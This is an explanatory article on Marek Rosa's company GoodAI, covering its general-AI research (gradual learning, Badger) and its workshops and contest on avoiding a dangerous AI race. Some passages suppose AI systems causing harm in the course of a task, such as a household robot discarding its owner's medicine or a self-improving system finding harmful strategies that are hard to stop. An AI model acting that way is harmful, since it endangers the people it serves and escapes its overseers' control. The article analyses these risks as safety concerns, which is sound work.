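# Marek Rosa and GoodAI on building general AI and avoiding an AI race

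## Who Marek Rosa is and what GoodAI was founded to do

Marek Rosa is a Slovak programmer and game developer who runs two companies in Prague. Keen Software House makes *Space Engineers*, a game about building ships and stations in space. Rosa founded the other, GoodAI, in 2014 with money from that game. Its aim was general AI, meaning an AI that can learn and do most intellectual tasks about as well as most humans. In 2017 and 2018, GoodAI ran workshops and a prize contest on how to stop developers from racing each other to build such a system and neglecting safety. The company has since moved to autonomous drones and agents that run on language models.

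### From games to an AI company

By his own account, Rosa went into games partly to pay for AI. He had wanted to build a human-level AI since childhood, and he spent his early years as a programmer on computer graphics. In *The 5 Million Dollar General AI Challenge*, Rosa (2017) explained that a successful game could make him rich enough to fund general AI, while starting with AI and moving to games made no sense to him. He wrote this after the plan had worked, so his account may be neater than the plan was at the time. When he started a blog in June 2011, Rosa (2011) introduced himself in *Blogging started* simply as the guy who began the development of *Miner Wars*, his first space game.

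Rosa began writing *Miner Wars* and its software engine, VRAGE, alone, then a few volunteers joined and the project became a studio. Keen Software House gives 2010 as its founding year. Radio Prague's *Keen Software House founder Marek Rosa on sandbox hit Space Engineers* gives 2007, which may include work done before the studio existed. The company took no investors, and its profile lists Rosa as the only owner, so he could spend its profits as he liked.

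*Space Engineers*, the studio's second title, is a sandbox game with no story or final goal. Players mine asteroids, refine what they find and build with it. Rosa told Radio Prague that he bought a few banner advertisements as a trial and decided they were not worth the money. The game had sold a million copies by then and has now sold almost five million.

In January 2014 Rosa set up an AI team inside the studio. He made it public in April 2015, when it had 15 computer scientists and engineers. In *Introducing our general artificial intelligence project with my personal $10M investment*, Rosa (2015) promised $10 million of his own money, and more if the work needed it. On 7 July 2015 the team became a sister company, GoodAI. Rosa (2015) presented it in *Announcing GoodAI*, along with Brain Simulator, a free visual tool for designing artificial "brains". In the games press, Rock Paper Shotgun's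 *You Wot?* mocked the plan as a bit late for an April Fool.

Rosa expected GoodAI to eventually earn royalties on products that used its technology. He told AI Business in *Marek Rosa and GoodAI* (2016) that in the meantime the company had enough money to do basic research without having to release a product in the next year or two. In the summer of 2016 he said GoodAI had 30 researchers, though the company's timeline lists 20 for that August. He was still the sole funder and planned to keep at least $10 million in reserve. Outside investors often push a company to hurry, but GoodAI had none, so any such pressure came from Rosa.

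### General AI, self-improvement and the race

A developer of narrow AI knows the task beforehand, trains a system for it and can measure how well the system does. In prg.ai's interview *Marek Rosa* (2022), Rosa said that a developer of general AI has to assume the task is unknown, so the system must adapt to whatever comes or invent its own tasks to prepare for it. He conceded that this also makes progress hard to measure.

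AlphaGo Zero learned Go without examples of human play and beat the program that had beaten the champions. Speaking to Velinger (2018) for *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence*, Olga Afanasjeva, GoodAI's chief operating officer, still classed it as narrow AI because its skill did not carry over easily to anything else.

Much of Rosa's hope for general AI rested on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself. In April 2015 he described a loop in which engineers build a computer with the cognitive capability of a smart human and ask it to design a better version of its own hardware and software. The better version then gets the same request, and so on. Rosa expected exponential growth and, "in a very short period of time", a machine perhaps a million times more capable than a person.

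If every round doubles capability, twenty rounds multiply it by about a million. The doubling is an assumption, and Rosa gave no evidence in that post for constant gains. If each round improves capability less than the one before, or takes longer, growth slows and may level off far below a million times the starting level. His later writing was more careful. In 2017 he listed as an open problem how to keep a self-improving system from degrading until it could no longer improve at all.

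An AI race is a competition to build or deploy powerful AI first, in which developers may neglect safety or break agreements. GoodAI's announcement for a May 2017 workshop described the danger as neglecting safety in favor of faster deployment. Rosa (2018) added the point about agreements in January 2018 in *Launch of “Solving the AI Race” round of the General AI Challenge*, which opened a contest for ways to reduce the risk.

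In a winner-takes-all race, the first to finish gains a lead that the others cannot close. Self-improving AI could create such a lead. Suppose two laboratories both build a system that doubles its capability every month, but one does so six months before the other. The leader's system will be 64 times as capable as its rival's for as long as both keep doubling. If the gains run out at some common ceiling, the second laboratory catches up and being first matters much less. How dangerous a race looks therefore depends a good deal on what one believes about self-improvement, and in 2015 Rosa believed the strong version, in which the gains keep compounding. He wrote that one dollar put into an AI company could soon be worth millions of times more, a return no other business could offer, which would give people a reason to race.

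### "As fast as possible"

GoodAI gradually added speed to its mission. In April 2015 the mission was to build artificial brains, be useful to humanity and understand the universe. In July Rosa added a personal wish to get there "as fast as possible" because of the good that general AI would do. A year later, *GoodAI One Year Later* (Rosa, 2016) gave the mission as developing general AI as fast as possible to help humanity and understand the universe, with "as fast as possible" on its own line. Rosa repeated this wording in February 2017.

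In 2016, GoodAI set up a clock in its office that counted down to general AI, to keep the team focused. When Rosa wrote about it in February 2017, it showed 3,482 days left, which puts zero at about the start of September 2026. Asked for a real forecast, Rosa said he did not know, and that general AI could take 3 years or 30.

GoodAI's mission statement included speed but not safety. That is in tension with its campaign against racing, because GoodAI itself warned that developers would give up safety for speed. Rosa argued for hurrying on the grounds that each day without general AI is another day of humanity struggling with hard problems. This argument is awkward too, because if it is a good reason for GoodAI to hurry, it is an equally good one for every other laboratory, including the careless ones.

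Something can be said on his side. Wanting a technology soon is different from wanting to be the first to have it, and Rosa said repeatedly that he preferred to share the work. He told AI Business that the few companies aiming at general AI had a chance to build a good future together, and that "cooperation always wins out over competition". GoodAI gave away its tools and planned to hand open research problems to outside groups and hobbyists. (He had written nearly the same sentence under his April 2015 post, but there the subject was whether a vastly smarter AI would turn on humans. A reader had suggested that being nice to people would be the easier course for it, and Rosa agreed.)

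This answers the objection about rivalry but not the one about pace. If researchers cooperate to build general AI sooner, they have less time for safety work, whoever finishes first, unless they speed up that work too. In April 2015 Rosa said the risks would be handled carefully "when the time comes", but by August 2016 one of GoodAI's four working groups was an AI safety team. It was meant to find a safe path for the company's technology and form an alliance of researchers committed to safe development. Six months later, although GoodAI was trying to reach self-improving AI quickly, Rosa listed how to postpone or stop an AI's self-improvement once it had started as a question still open.

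In May 2017, GoodAI's programme covered both aims, with a talk in Berlin on 10 May about how to get to general AI fast and a workshop in Prague on 28 May about how to avoid a race to it.

### The AI Roadmap Institute and the General AI Challenge

Both of those events belonged to the AI Roadmap Institute, the first of two bodies that GoodAI created to bring in people from outside. GoodAI used "roadmap" to mean a diagram of possible paths to general AI or through an AI race, showing states, actors and decisions. The institute opened on 8 December 2016 at a workshop of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference in Barcelona. Rosa and Feyereisl made the case for it in *Consolidating the Search for General AI*, a position paper for that workshop. They argued that researchers work within narrow specialities and use their own vocabularies, so it is hard to tell whether two groups are on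 the same path or which parts of it nobody is working on.

The institute was to collect different groups' roadmaps and redraw them in common terms that did not depend on any one design. A summary would then show where the paths branched and met, which stages needed new research and which milestones anyone could test. As a small example of the method, Rosa and Feyereisl compared GoodAI's own training environment, the School for AI, with another research group's CommAI-env. Both taught through graded series of tasks. In the School for AI the learner was placed in a visual world, while in CommAI-env it received only messages from a teacher. Rosa and Feyereisl suspected that the language-only approach would make it harder to compare the difficulty of tasks, but they called the two environments complementary because nobody had settled how much sensory experience it takes to understand language.

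The AI Roadmap Institute covered two kinds of roadmap, one for reaching general AI and one for keeping humanity safe during and after its development. Its motto, on GoodAI's *AI Roadmap Institute* page, combined both aims in the phrase "accelerating the search for safe human-level artificial intelligence". Rosa called the institute independent, but it looks more like a GoodAI department with outside advisers. GoodAI's staff list has Rosa as founder and Jan Feyereisl, a GoodAI senior research scientist, as executive director. The advisers included Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville and Julian Togelius of New York University.

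The second body was the General AI Challenge, a prize contest that Rosa and Feyereisl had proposed in the same paper as a "monetary stimulus" for the field, one of several measures to speed up the search. It opened on 15 February 2017, and *First round of General AI Challenge just launched* (Rosa, 2017) announced $5 million in prizes over several years. A GoodAI employee told a worried reader that the company would have no exclusive rights to the solutions and that all entrants could share their own. GoodAI also hoped to find new colleagues among the entrants.

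GoodAI's later summary of the Challenge lists two rounds. The first, on gradual learning, was for programs that learn new skills by reusing old ones, and the second, Solving the AI Race, was for ideas rather than code. The first round offered $50,000, but finalists received $7,000 in total, according to Afanasjeva's slides from March 2018. GoodAI awarded $15,000 for the second round in July 2018. Together the awards came to $22,000, less than half of one percent of the announced fund.

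### GoodAI in Prague

Rosa told prg.ai that he never considered founding the company anywhere else. In 2014 he thought a slump in AI might be coming, but that GoodAI could continue through it with talented people, a good idea and enough planning. He first spoke publicly about the project in March 2015, at the Czech Technical University in Prague.

The largest event GoodAI helped organise was the Human-Level AI conference, held in Prague in August 2018. It combined three existing conferences, on artificial general intelligence, biologically inspired cognitive architectures, and combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. New York hosted the first such gathering in 2016, according to Besold (2018) in *Call for Papers for AGI'18, BICA'18, and NeSy'18*. Rosa (2018), in *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018*, credited his own team with organising the Prague conference. But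 according to GoodAI's *HLAI Conference* page, the researcher Tarek Besold created the event, and GoodAI was the local host and ran it on a non-profit basis. GoodAI also added a track for a wider audience and two panels, one of them with the finalists of the race contest.

More than 500 people came to hear over 40 speakers, including some from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Facebook. The City of Prague and the Czech Technical University were among the partners. Midway through, the organisers asked attendees online when they expected general AI, and Afanasjeva told Velinger that more than 40 percent had answered within five to ten years. People who travel to a conference on human-level AI are more likely than most researchers to think it is near, so the figure is weak evidence of what the wider field believed.

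One speaker was Tomáš Mikolov, a Czech researcher then at Facebook. He had co-written the paper that introduced CommAI-env, and Quartz's *There's $5 million in prize money to build Facebook's vision* had reported in 2017 that GoodAI was working with Facebook researchers on the Challenge. By October 2020 Mikolov had a team at the Czech Technical University, and GoodAI gave it the first grant from a new $300,000 programme to work on questions raised by GoodAI's own research (Czech Technical University, 2020). GoodAI also worked with a University of Cambridge centre on the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest that IEEE Spectrum's *Animal-AI Olympics tests AI on intelligence tasks for crows and chimps* described as a new way to evaluate progress towards general AI.

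These ties are financial and organisational, and they do not show that other laboratories adopted GoodAI's methods. Google DeepMind, one of the largest laboratories, did use Rosa's game, though. It trained and tested SIMA 2 partly in *Space Engineers*, as Keen Software House announced in *DeepMind's SIMA 2 Learns, Plays, and Explores in Space Engineers* (2025). SIMA 2 is an agent that follows instructions in human language in virtual worlds.

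## Teaching general AI step by step

Brain Simulator, GoodAI's tool for designing an artificial brain, did not specify what such a brain should learn or in what order. In November 2016, Rosa and Feyereisl addressed that question in *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*. They thought designing the lessons deserved as much effort as designing the learner.

### Intelligence as a search

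Rosa and Feyereisl treated intelligence as a tool for finding the best available solution to a problem quickly and with few resources. They used "skill" for anything that narrows the search for solutions or points it somewhere more promising, such as the ability to recognise a face, a rule of thumb or an algorithm. A skill does not have to work every time. It is also a bias, because it steers the search towards some solutions and away from others.

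Gradual learning keeps the search small by building each new skill on old ones. Suppose a task takes ten correct moves in a row, with ten options for each move. If the learner finds out only at the end whether it has succeeded, it has ten billion possible sequences to search. If a teacher splits the task into five lessons of two moves each, each lesson has only 100 possible sequences, for a total of 500. This reduction depends on someone knowing how to split the task.

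In what Rosa and Feyereisl called guided learning, a teacher chooses what the system should learn next, so that it does not waste time repeating searches that evolution and society have already done. In their example, a newborn child who has to get to the airport has almost no chance of finding the way by trying things at random. If her parents first teach her to crawl, then to walk and open doors, she can use those skills to get there. The parents do not need to know about the airport when they teach her to walk, and she can use the same skills if she later becomes a dentist. For the same reason, the developers of a general AI would not have to fix one overall objective at the beginning.

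Rosa and Feyereisl planned to teach the system in stages. Programmers would build in a few very general abilities, including the ability to acquire more. A teacher would then correct the system's errors while it learned simple things, such as how the world works and how to communicate in a basic language. Specific facts, such as the capital of the Czech Republic, could come later. Once the system understood language well enough, the teacher could give instructions and feedback in words, and the system would explore more on its own. At human level, it would accept any goal and keep improving itself. Rosa and Feyereisl still considered some solved problems, such as chess, to be open because they wanted a system that learned chess by building on simpler skills.

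### Would a taught system be safer?

Rosa and Feyereisl also made a safety argument for gradual learning. The teacher chooses which skills the system learns, and so may have better control over what it knows. When a user later sets a goal, using an existing skill is much easier than discovering a new one, so the system will probably try what it already knows. A child, for example, will walk to the airport and open doors rather than learn to fly. A system that invents less new behaviour has fewer chances to find a harmful strategy. They concluded that the risk "could be reduced" compared with training a system on a single objective.

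It is plausible that people can better predict a system that mostly recombines skills they have inspected than one that does whatever scores well. But the safety argument for step-by-step teaching assumes that the danger lies mainly in new behaviour, and combining familiar skills in new ways can also cause harm. A household robot that knows how to collect small objects, carry a bag and open the front door could throw out its owner's medicine when asked to tidy up. A teacher can check ten skills one by one, but those skills can form ten billion different ten-step sequences if they can be repeated.

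The system tends to reuse the skills it was taught, but this is not guaranteed. If those skills cannot achieve the goal, or if the user rewards speed and a faster method exists, the system has an incentive to search for something new. Rosa and Feyereisl also plan for it to explore more as it matures and to improve itself at the end. The protection that reuse provides would therefore weaken as the system became more capable, which is when a harmful strategy could do the most damage.

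Rosa and Feyereisl cited Jessica Taylor's 2016 work on quantilizers for support. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q, whereas a maximiser always takes the action with the highest score. A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the average harm of the ordinary actions, or 100 times if q is one percent, even if the score is badly designed. Their own system had no equivalent of q and would prefer familiar behaviour by some unknown amount, so nobody could calculate a limit on its harm.

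They acknowledged other weaknesses. A child who can walk may never discover flying, even if flying would be better, because "it will simply walk every time". Their safety argument relies on this same habit, so a designer who trains it away to get better solutions also gives up some of the protection. They also expected to withdraw the teacher's feedback eventually, and admitted they had no guarantee that the system would then keep working as expected and "not descend into chaos". Teaching might take more people than anyone could supply. Without a formal theory, they could not measure how hard a task was, which makes it difficult to put lessons in the right order.

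### The gradual learning round of 2017

The first round of the General AI Challenge gave outsiders a small, self-contained version of the problem. *General AI Challenge Round One* (Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues, 2017) describes the rules. An agent exchanged bytes with the CommAI environment, which rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones. To solve one instance of a task, the agent had to collect a set number of rewards without a penalty in between. After enough quick successes in a row, it moved on to the next task, but nothing in the stream of bytes marked the change.

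The simplest exercises, the micro-tasks, were meant to give the agent some basic knowledge. In the harder mini-tasks, it might have to work out whether a string of characters followed a simple grammar. Mini-tasks are easy for educated people because they already know so much, but extremely hard for an agent that starts with no knowledge and gets only an occasional reward.

Feyereisl and colleagues defined gradual learning by counting steps. Write S(C) for the number of steps a fresh agent needs for task C, and S(C | A, B) for the number it needs after learning tasks A and B. The agent shows gradual learning if

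S(C | A, B) < S(C).

If a fresh agent needs 10,000 steps and an experienced one needs 4,000, the earlier lessons seem to have helped. The organisers conceded that passing this test does not prove that gradual learning has taken place. They also required that learning C should not ruin the agent's grasp of B:

S(B | A, B, C) ≤ c × S(B | A, B),

where c is "some constant of the agent". This is a loose condition unless someone fixes c beforehand, since a large enough c would excuse almost any amount of forgetting.

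The main prize was for the agent that completed an unseen curriculum in the fewest steps, within 24 hours. More than 500 people from 56 countries registered, as Rosa (2017) reported in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge*. GoodAI received 13 submissions, eight of them with agents. It tested the agents on a secret variation of the public curriculum and added a "scrambler" to favour general solutions, which also made the test much harder. No agent finished the curriculum. According to GoodAI's *Gradual learning*, the best one completed nearly 25 percent of the tasks, and some spent the whole 24 hours on the first task.

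GoodAI therefore kept the $30,000 it had set aside for performance. All 13 submissions could also compete in a second category, for the best idea. GoodAI staff shortlisted six, which a jury of outside experts and GoodAI staff then scored. The jury found the top four closely comparable and wanted more evidence that any of them was on the way to robust gradual learning. It named no winner and split the $7,000 second prize among the four finalists: Dan Barry, a former astronaut; Andrés del Campo Novales, a software engineer; Andreas Ipp, a physicist; and Susumu Katayama, an AI researcher. Del Campo Novales had heard of the contest two months before the deadline and worked on his entry for almost 150 hours in his spare time.

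The agents mostly failed too early to test gradual learning properly, because an agent has to solve six tasks before it can show that they help it learn a seventh faster. Some of the trouble came from the contest itself. GoodAI found that an interface with 256 possible values had caused needless technical difficulties, and that some early tasks had switched to a new instance too soon. Eight agents built in six months are weak evidence about whether gradual learning leads to general AI, especially as the contest did not compare it with any other approach, but they do suggest that no entrant had a working method ready.

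Rosa promised to continue the gradual learning round in 2018, and GoodAI kept the unsolved tasks secret so it could reuse them. GoodAI's *Round results* reports no second attempt.

### Badger, an agent made of experts

In December 2019, GoodAI published its own design in *BADGER* (Rosa, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2019), which proposed an agent that learns how to learn. The team named the agent after the honey badger, which they admired for its creative problem-solving and grit. In the 2016 plan, people would build in or teach the essential skills, but with Badger, GoodAI hoped that an automated search would find the method of learning.

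A Badger agent contains many "experts", which are usually small neural networks. They all follow the same policy, a rule that turns what an expert receives and remembers into messages and new memories. Each expert has its own memory. The policy and network weights stay fixed during the agent's life, so the agent learns by changing what its experts remember and send to each other.

Rosa and colleagues made the experts share a policy to encourage the search for that policy to find a general method of coordination. A single expert is too small to store the solutions to every task, so the experts would work out each solution together. Sharing also lets a developer enlarge the agent by adding copies of an expert, without training the policy again.

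Their main experiment, a guessing game, shows how the two loops of learning fit together. In one version the agent has three experts and must guess three hidden numbers in 20 steps. After each guess, only one expert receives an error signal showing how far off the guess was, so it has to pass the information on. The experts exchange messages, update their memories and guess again. These steps make up the inner loop, during which the policy does not change.

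Training changes the policy in the outer loop. After a set of games, the training program measures the agent's errors and adjusts the weights that all the experts share. The agent then plays more games with the new policy, and the cycle repeats. When training ends, the developers freeze the policy, and the agent has only its inner loop for finding numbers it has not encountered before.

Rosa and colleagues trained the agent with two objectives. When only the guess at step 20 counted, the agent's output swung back and forth and landed on the target at the last step. When they rewarded speed, it moved towards the target as fast as it could and tried to stay there. Nobody had programmed either strategy. Unprogrammed strategies are harmless in a guessing game, but they make it harder to apply the 2016 safety argument, which relied on a teacher who knows which skills the system has. Rosa and colleagues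 expected it to be hard in Badger to tell whether a pattern of messages was a skill, a way of learning or a way of improving the learning. They wanted to inspect the experts' communication as well as the agent's behaviour.

Another experiment tested whether the agent could handle more numbers than it had trained on. An agent trained on three numbers did best with three, but with other amounts it still beat both chance and the simple strategy of giving the same answer for every number. The researchers then trained it on six, and finally on anything from three to six, with between 5 and 40 experts. This version coped with up to ten numbers, the most they tried, though its guesses got worse beyond the trained range. The training took 300,000 batches of games, and the lessons had to be carefully ordered. If the researchers skipped an easier opening stage, the agent got stuck giving the average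 of the hidden numbers for every answer.

The results support the narrow claim that a fixed policy can find answers to new examples of one kind of problem and can handle somewhat larger ones. Rosa and colleagues did not claim much more. All their prototypes worked on toy tasks, and they thought the policies were probably specific to those tasks and would not scale. Three years after the framework, they still listed evidence of gradual learning among their next steps.

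### Why Badger was hard to train

The two loops create a long chain of optimisation. To improve the policy, the training program has to trace an error back through every step of the inner loop and every exchange of messages within each step, and the useful signal can get lost on the way. Rosa and colleagues estimated that the outer loop could easily multiply the computation needed by 100 to 1,000. They argued that all methods of learning to learn share this problem, and that a one-time thousandfold increase would be worthwhile if it made everyone's later training 5 percent faster. That calculation is fair only if the resulting policy works for everyone's tasks, which they had not yet shown.

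Because the experts share a policy, they all do the same thing if they start with the same memory and receive the same input, which makes having many of them useless. To prevent this, GoodAI tried giving them random initial memories, different inputs or explicit identifiers.

Šimánek (2020), in *Trainability of Badger*, studied how a small version of Badger learned the guessing game. It first guessed zero for every number, then another single value for all of them, and finally learned the numbers one at a time. Between these stages, training went through long plateaus with almost no progress. Šimánek attributed most of this to symmetry. The experts are interchangeable at the start, and so are the hidden numbers, since a better guess for one reduces the error exactly as much as a better guess for another. Nothing therefore steers training in one of these directions over the others. Progress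 resumed only after the experts had become more different from each other.

He also found that each additional expert contributed less new information in this game. Beyond a certain number, more experts only slowed training. Rosa and colleagues had seen performance improve with more experts on a related task, so whether Badger can grow as easily as hoped seems to depend on the problem.

The agent was also limited in which tasks it could represent. In *Task Representation for Badger*, Guttenberg (2020) looked for a way to write down the solution to any task so that an agent could follow it. Randomly generated neural networks covered too narrow a range of behaviour. Choosing networks for their diversity helped a good deal, but they still could not capture solutions to tasks as complex as Atari games.

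### Later versions and the grants

By June 2021 Badger had become a family of designs. GoodAI (2021) described six of them in its research roadmap and reported the clearest progress on Koopman Badger, a learned optimiser, which is a program that has learned to train other programs. It worked over much longer training runs than earlier learned optimisers and did better on unfamiliar tasks, though the roadmap gave no figures. GoodAI still planned to make it learn gradually. Another version let every expert attend to every other, so doubling the number of experts roughly quadrupled the computation required. A third was meant to learn its whole learning process without the standard training method, but it did not yet have a minimal working agent. Work on learned optimisers continued, and *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (2022) cites the Badger paper and thanks Rosa for making the research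 possible.

GoodAI also took Badger towards simulated societies, in which agents pass knowledge to each other much as people pass on culture. GoodAI's *Badger Architecture* describes simulations with 100,000 agents running at more than 30 steps per second. In one example, 5,000 agents gather food and form groups. These simulations are far larger than the 2019 prototypes, which had about a hundred experts, but gathering food in a simulation is still far from the practical tasks GoodAI had planned to try next.

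More computing power might not have been enough. GoodAI's *Research Diary* (2021) pointed out that adding experts gives an agent more computing capacity, but the supply of data limits most modern AI.

In August 2020, GoodAI announced a grant programme for outside work on Badger's open questions (GoodAI, 2020). The first award went to Mikolov's team, and GoodAI has since put the total awarded at $900,000. GoodAI's *Bayesian Online Meta-Learning for continual & gradual learning* (2021) announced a grant to Pauching Yap at University College London for work on learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. A group at MIT studied how to combine learned modules in new ways. Lisa Soros worked on an artificial chemistry in which reactions keep producing new molecules, so that an agent would never run out of things to learn. GoodAI's *Scalable Environment for Artificial Intelligence and Cumulative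 Culture* (2022) announced an award to Jakob Foerster at Oxford for research on how simple a world can be and still let a group of learning agents build up a culture.

Applicants had to show that their projects would advance the ideas behind Badger, and GoodAI received a non-exclusive licence to use the results. The company said in an email interview for VentureBeat's *AI Weekly GoodAI aims to fund research on fundamental AI challenge* that it made sure the projects shared their intellectual property, though this did not necessarily mean "completely open". The grants led to at least eight papers, on subjects from robotic manipulation to generating game content.

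These papers did not settle whether Badger worked as intended. The topics GoodAI suggested to grant applicants included how to prove that an agent learns a new task in its inner loop, instead of drawing on what the outer loop has already put into the policy. They also included how to prove that the policy would work on tasks unlike those it was trained on. GoodAI no longer gives new grants.

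## Guiding the AI race through cooperation

In May 2017, while programmers were still working on entries for the gradual learning round, GoodAI began preparing another round on how to keep a race to general AI from becoming dangerous. Its workshops on the subject drew on a short Oxford paper that uses a little algebra to show why developers in a race would give up safety.

### Why a race rewards carelessness

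In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

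Suppose one team has capability 0.6, its rival has 0.5, and both choose a safety level of 0.8. The stronger team wins with a score of −0.2 against −0.3, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If the weaker team cuts its safety to 0.6, its score rises to −0.1 and it wins, but the chance of disaster doubles to 40 percent. The stronger team can retake the lead by cutting its own safety to just below 0.7, and the weaker team can respond again.

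How far this goes depends on how much the teams mind losing. Armstrong and colleagues gave a team a payoff of 1 for building a successful AI, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the "enmity" between them. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The lead here is 0.1. With e at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, which leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster. With e at 0.1, the weaker team no longer gains by reducing safety, and the leader can choose total safety.

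Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity (e) of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a team that knows both also takes them when it is strong and has a rival close behind. Complete ignorance is always safest in the model. When enmity is low and skill matters little, however, teams that know both capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

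The paper recommended reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or merging projects. GoodAI also wanted more trust, but hoped to build it through openness. Openness is safe only if developers can share their aims without revealing how close they are to general AI.

### Small steps first

Six people attended the Prague workshop in May 2017. Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017), who did not include Rosa, published the results in *Avoiding the Precipice*. They expected a winner-takes-all race and feared that "lengthy and tedious" safety work would stop being a priority.

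The group drew two kinds of roadmap. One is a timeline of the period before general AI exists, with actors, actions and risks placed beside the events they affect most. The other is a branching diagram that begins when a hypothetical company, C1, has just built the first general AI. Each point is a state of affairs, each link is a decision by C1, a government or a rogue actor, and traffic-light colours mark how well each path ends. Neither kind includes probabilities, so the roadmaps can suggest where a decision matters but not how much. The group considered adding probabilities, giving the example of a 25 percent chance of general AI within 15 years and a 75 percent chance of it taking 15 to 400 years.

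When the participants worked through the actors' dilemmas, they often found that cooperation would spread safety measures and ease the race. They proposed starting in areas with low commercial stakes, for example by training talent together or pairing safety researchers with companies. New members could join an alliance gradually and build trust. Problems such as bias and the difficulty of seeing how a system reaches its answers were good candidates for cooperation, because developers have to deal with them whether they expect general AI in five years or fifty.

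Their most original proposal was an "AI safety helpline" that would let anyone get free help from safety researchers without saying who they were or what they were building. A laboratory could therefore use it without losing its competitive edge or revealing its progress to rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowledge of rivals' progress can raise the risk. But the helpline would not help a laboratory that knows the safe course and rejects it because it is slow.

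Rosa announced the workshop's results on his blog in September 2017 and added some harder questions, which he did not answer. He asked what happens if other actors refuse to cooperate or if nobody knows they exist, and how anyone could get the winner of the race to keep earlier agreements or share general AI.

### From avoiding the race to guiding it

GoodAI and the AI Roadmap Institute held another workshop in Tokyo on 13 October 2017. The 14 participants included Rosa and Jaan Tallinn, who represented two organisations that work on catastrophic risks. In their write-up, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership still called the coming contest round "AI Race Avoidance" but said the name would probably change, because they were now proposing to "guide, manage or mitigate the pitfalls". GoodAI launched the round as "Solving the AI Race".

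One reason for the change was that competition can be useful. It focuses people and brings out the best solutions, whereas too much compromise can produce something nobody wanted. Rosa and colleagues also worried that alarming media coverage could lead to unnecessarily strict rules, and that developers might ignore them and accept the penalties. They compared this with a total ban on alcohol or gambling, which can drive the activity underground, while well-designed regulation can reduce the worst effects. They wrote that people were "at the moment" a greater risk than AI itself.

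Competition helps only in some races, as the Tokyo summary implies. In what it called co-evolutionary development, several actors at a similar level advance in small steps, as the Soviet Union and the United States did early in the space race. A developer who falls behind can learn from the leader and try again. In a winner-takes-all race there may be no second attempt, so rivals have a much stronger reason to take risks. The participants concluded that "it needs to be okay to come second", which in the Oxford model means lowering e.

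In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give a reason to doubt that any race to general AI is a useful stimulus. In their model, an AI is safe as long as its capability stays below the level its developer knows how to handle. Safety research raises that level, and the developer has to hold back if capability is about to cross it. A race makes holding back harder and leaves less time for safety research on systems of any given capability. The Tokyo participants hoped to keep the energy of competition without its dangers, but on this account both come from the same pressure to move quickly.

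### Who would share the benefits

The Prague summary had focused on safety, but even a perfectly safe general AI could give its owner a monopoly. In Tokyo, GoodAI added the worry that only a few people would benefit from powerful AI, and gave it equal weight in the contest.

Rosa and colleagues suggested a thought experiment known as the "veil of ignorance". If all developers assumed that someone else would build the first transformative AI, they would probably write rules that were good for humanity as a whole, since they would have to live under those rules after losing the race. This puts developers in much the same position as the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' safest case, who do not know how capable they are. The thought experiment is hard to apply, however, because a laboratory that is clearly ahead knows it and has less reason to protect itself against losing.

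The Tokyo summary's only mention of work and income is the question "Universal basic income?" in a list of related topics. A basic income would spread the money from AI but leave the system under its owner's control, so it would not by itself prevent a monopoly.

### The contest of 2018

The round ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018 and was open to policy proposals, analyses and roadmaps. Rosa (2018) reports in *Solving the AI Race finalists* that 194 people from 41 countries registered and GoodAI received 59 submissions. Its staff read them all and passed an anonymised shortlist to five judges, who scored each entry from 0 to 3 on impact, feasibility, acceptance (how likely the actors involved were to agree to the idea), integrity and novelty.

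GoodAI named the judges as Rosa, Danit Gal of Keio University, Roman Yampolskiy, Virginia Dignum of TU Delft and the investor Rodolfo Rosini. Rosa was paying for the prizes, Yampolskiy advised the AI Roadmap Institute and Gal had attended the Tokyo workshop, so most of the panel already had ties to the project.

Three entries won $3,000 each. They came from Kesavan Athimoolam, from Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, and from Ehrik Aldana. Three runners-up won $2,000 each: David Klimek, Gordon Worley, and the team of Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho, who proposed a guild of AI engineers.

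In *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), Aldana argued that the chances of an agreement between the United States and China depend on which of four standard games they are playing. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does best by cheating while the other cooperates, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint cheating. In Deadlock, both prefer joint cheating to joint cooperation, so there is no bargain to be made. In Chicken, joint cheating is the worst result for both. Aldana thought this game would be rare and gave the example of two countries that each have a superintelligence they have not yet released. In a Stag Hunt, both sides like joint cooperation best but will back out if they expect the other to.

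GoodAI's emphasis on trust makes most sense if the AI race is a Stag Hunt, where each side only needs to be confident that the other will keep its word. Trust is not enough in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a country that trusts its rival to cooperate still gains more by cheating than by cooperating.

Worley, in *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation*, assumed that companies are in the second situation and gave a numerical example. Two companies each spend $1 trillion on general AI, and the market is worth $4 trillion. If they tie, they split the market and each makes a profit of $1 trillion. If one secretly races while the other cooperates, it takes the whole market and makes $3 trillion, while the other loses its $1 trillion. A company makes $2 trillion more by racing than by cooperating, whatever its rival does, so only a penalty of more than $2 trillion would make cooperation the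 better choice.

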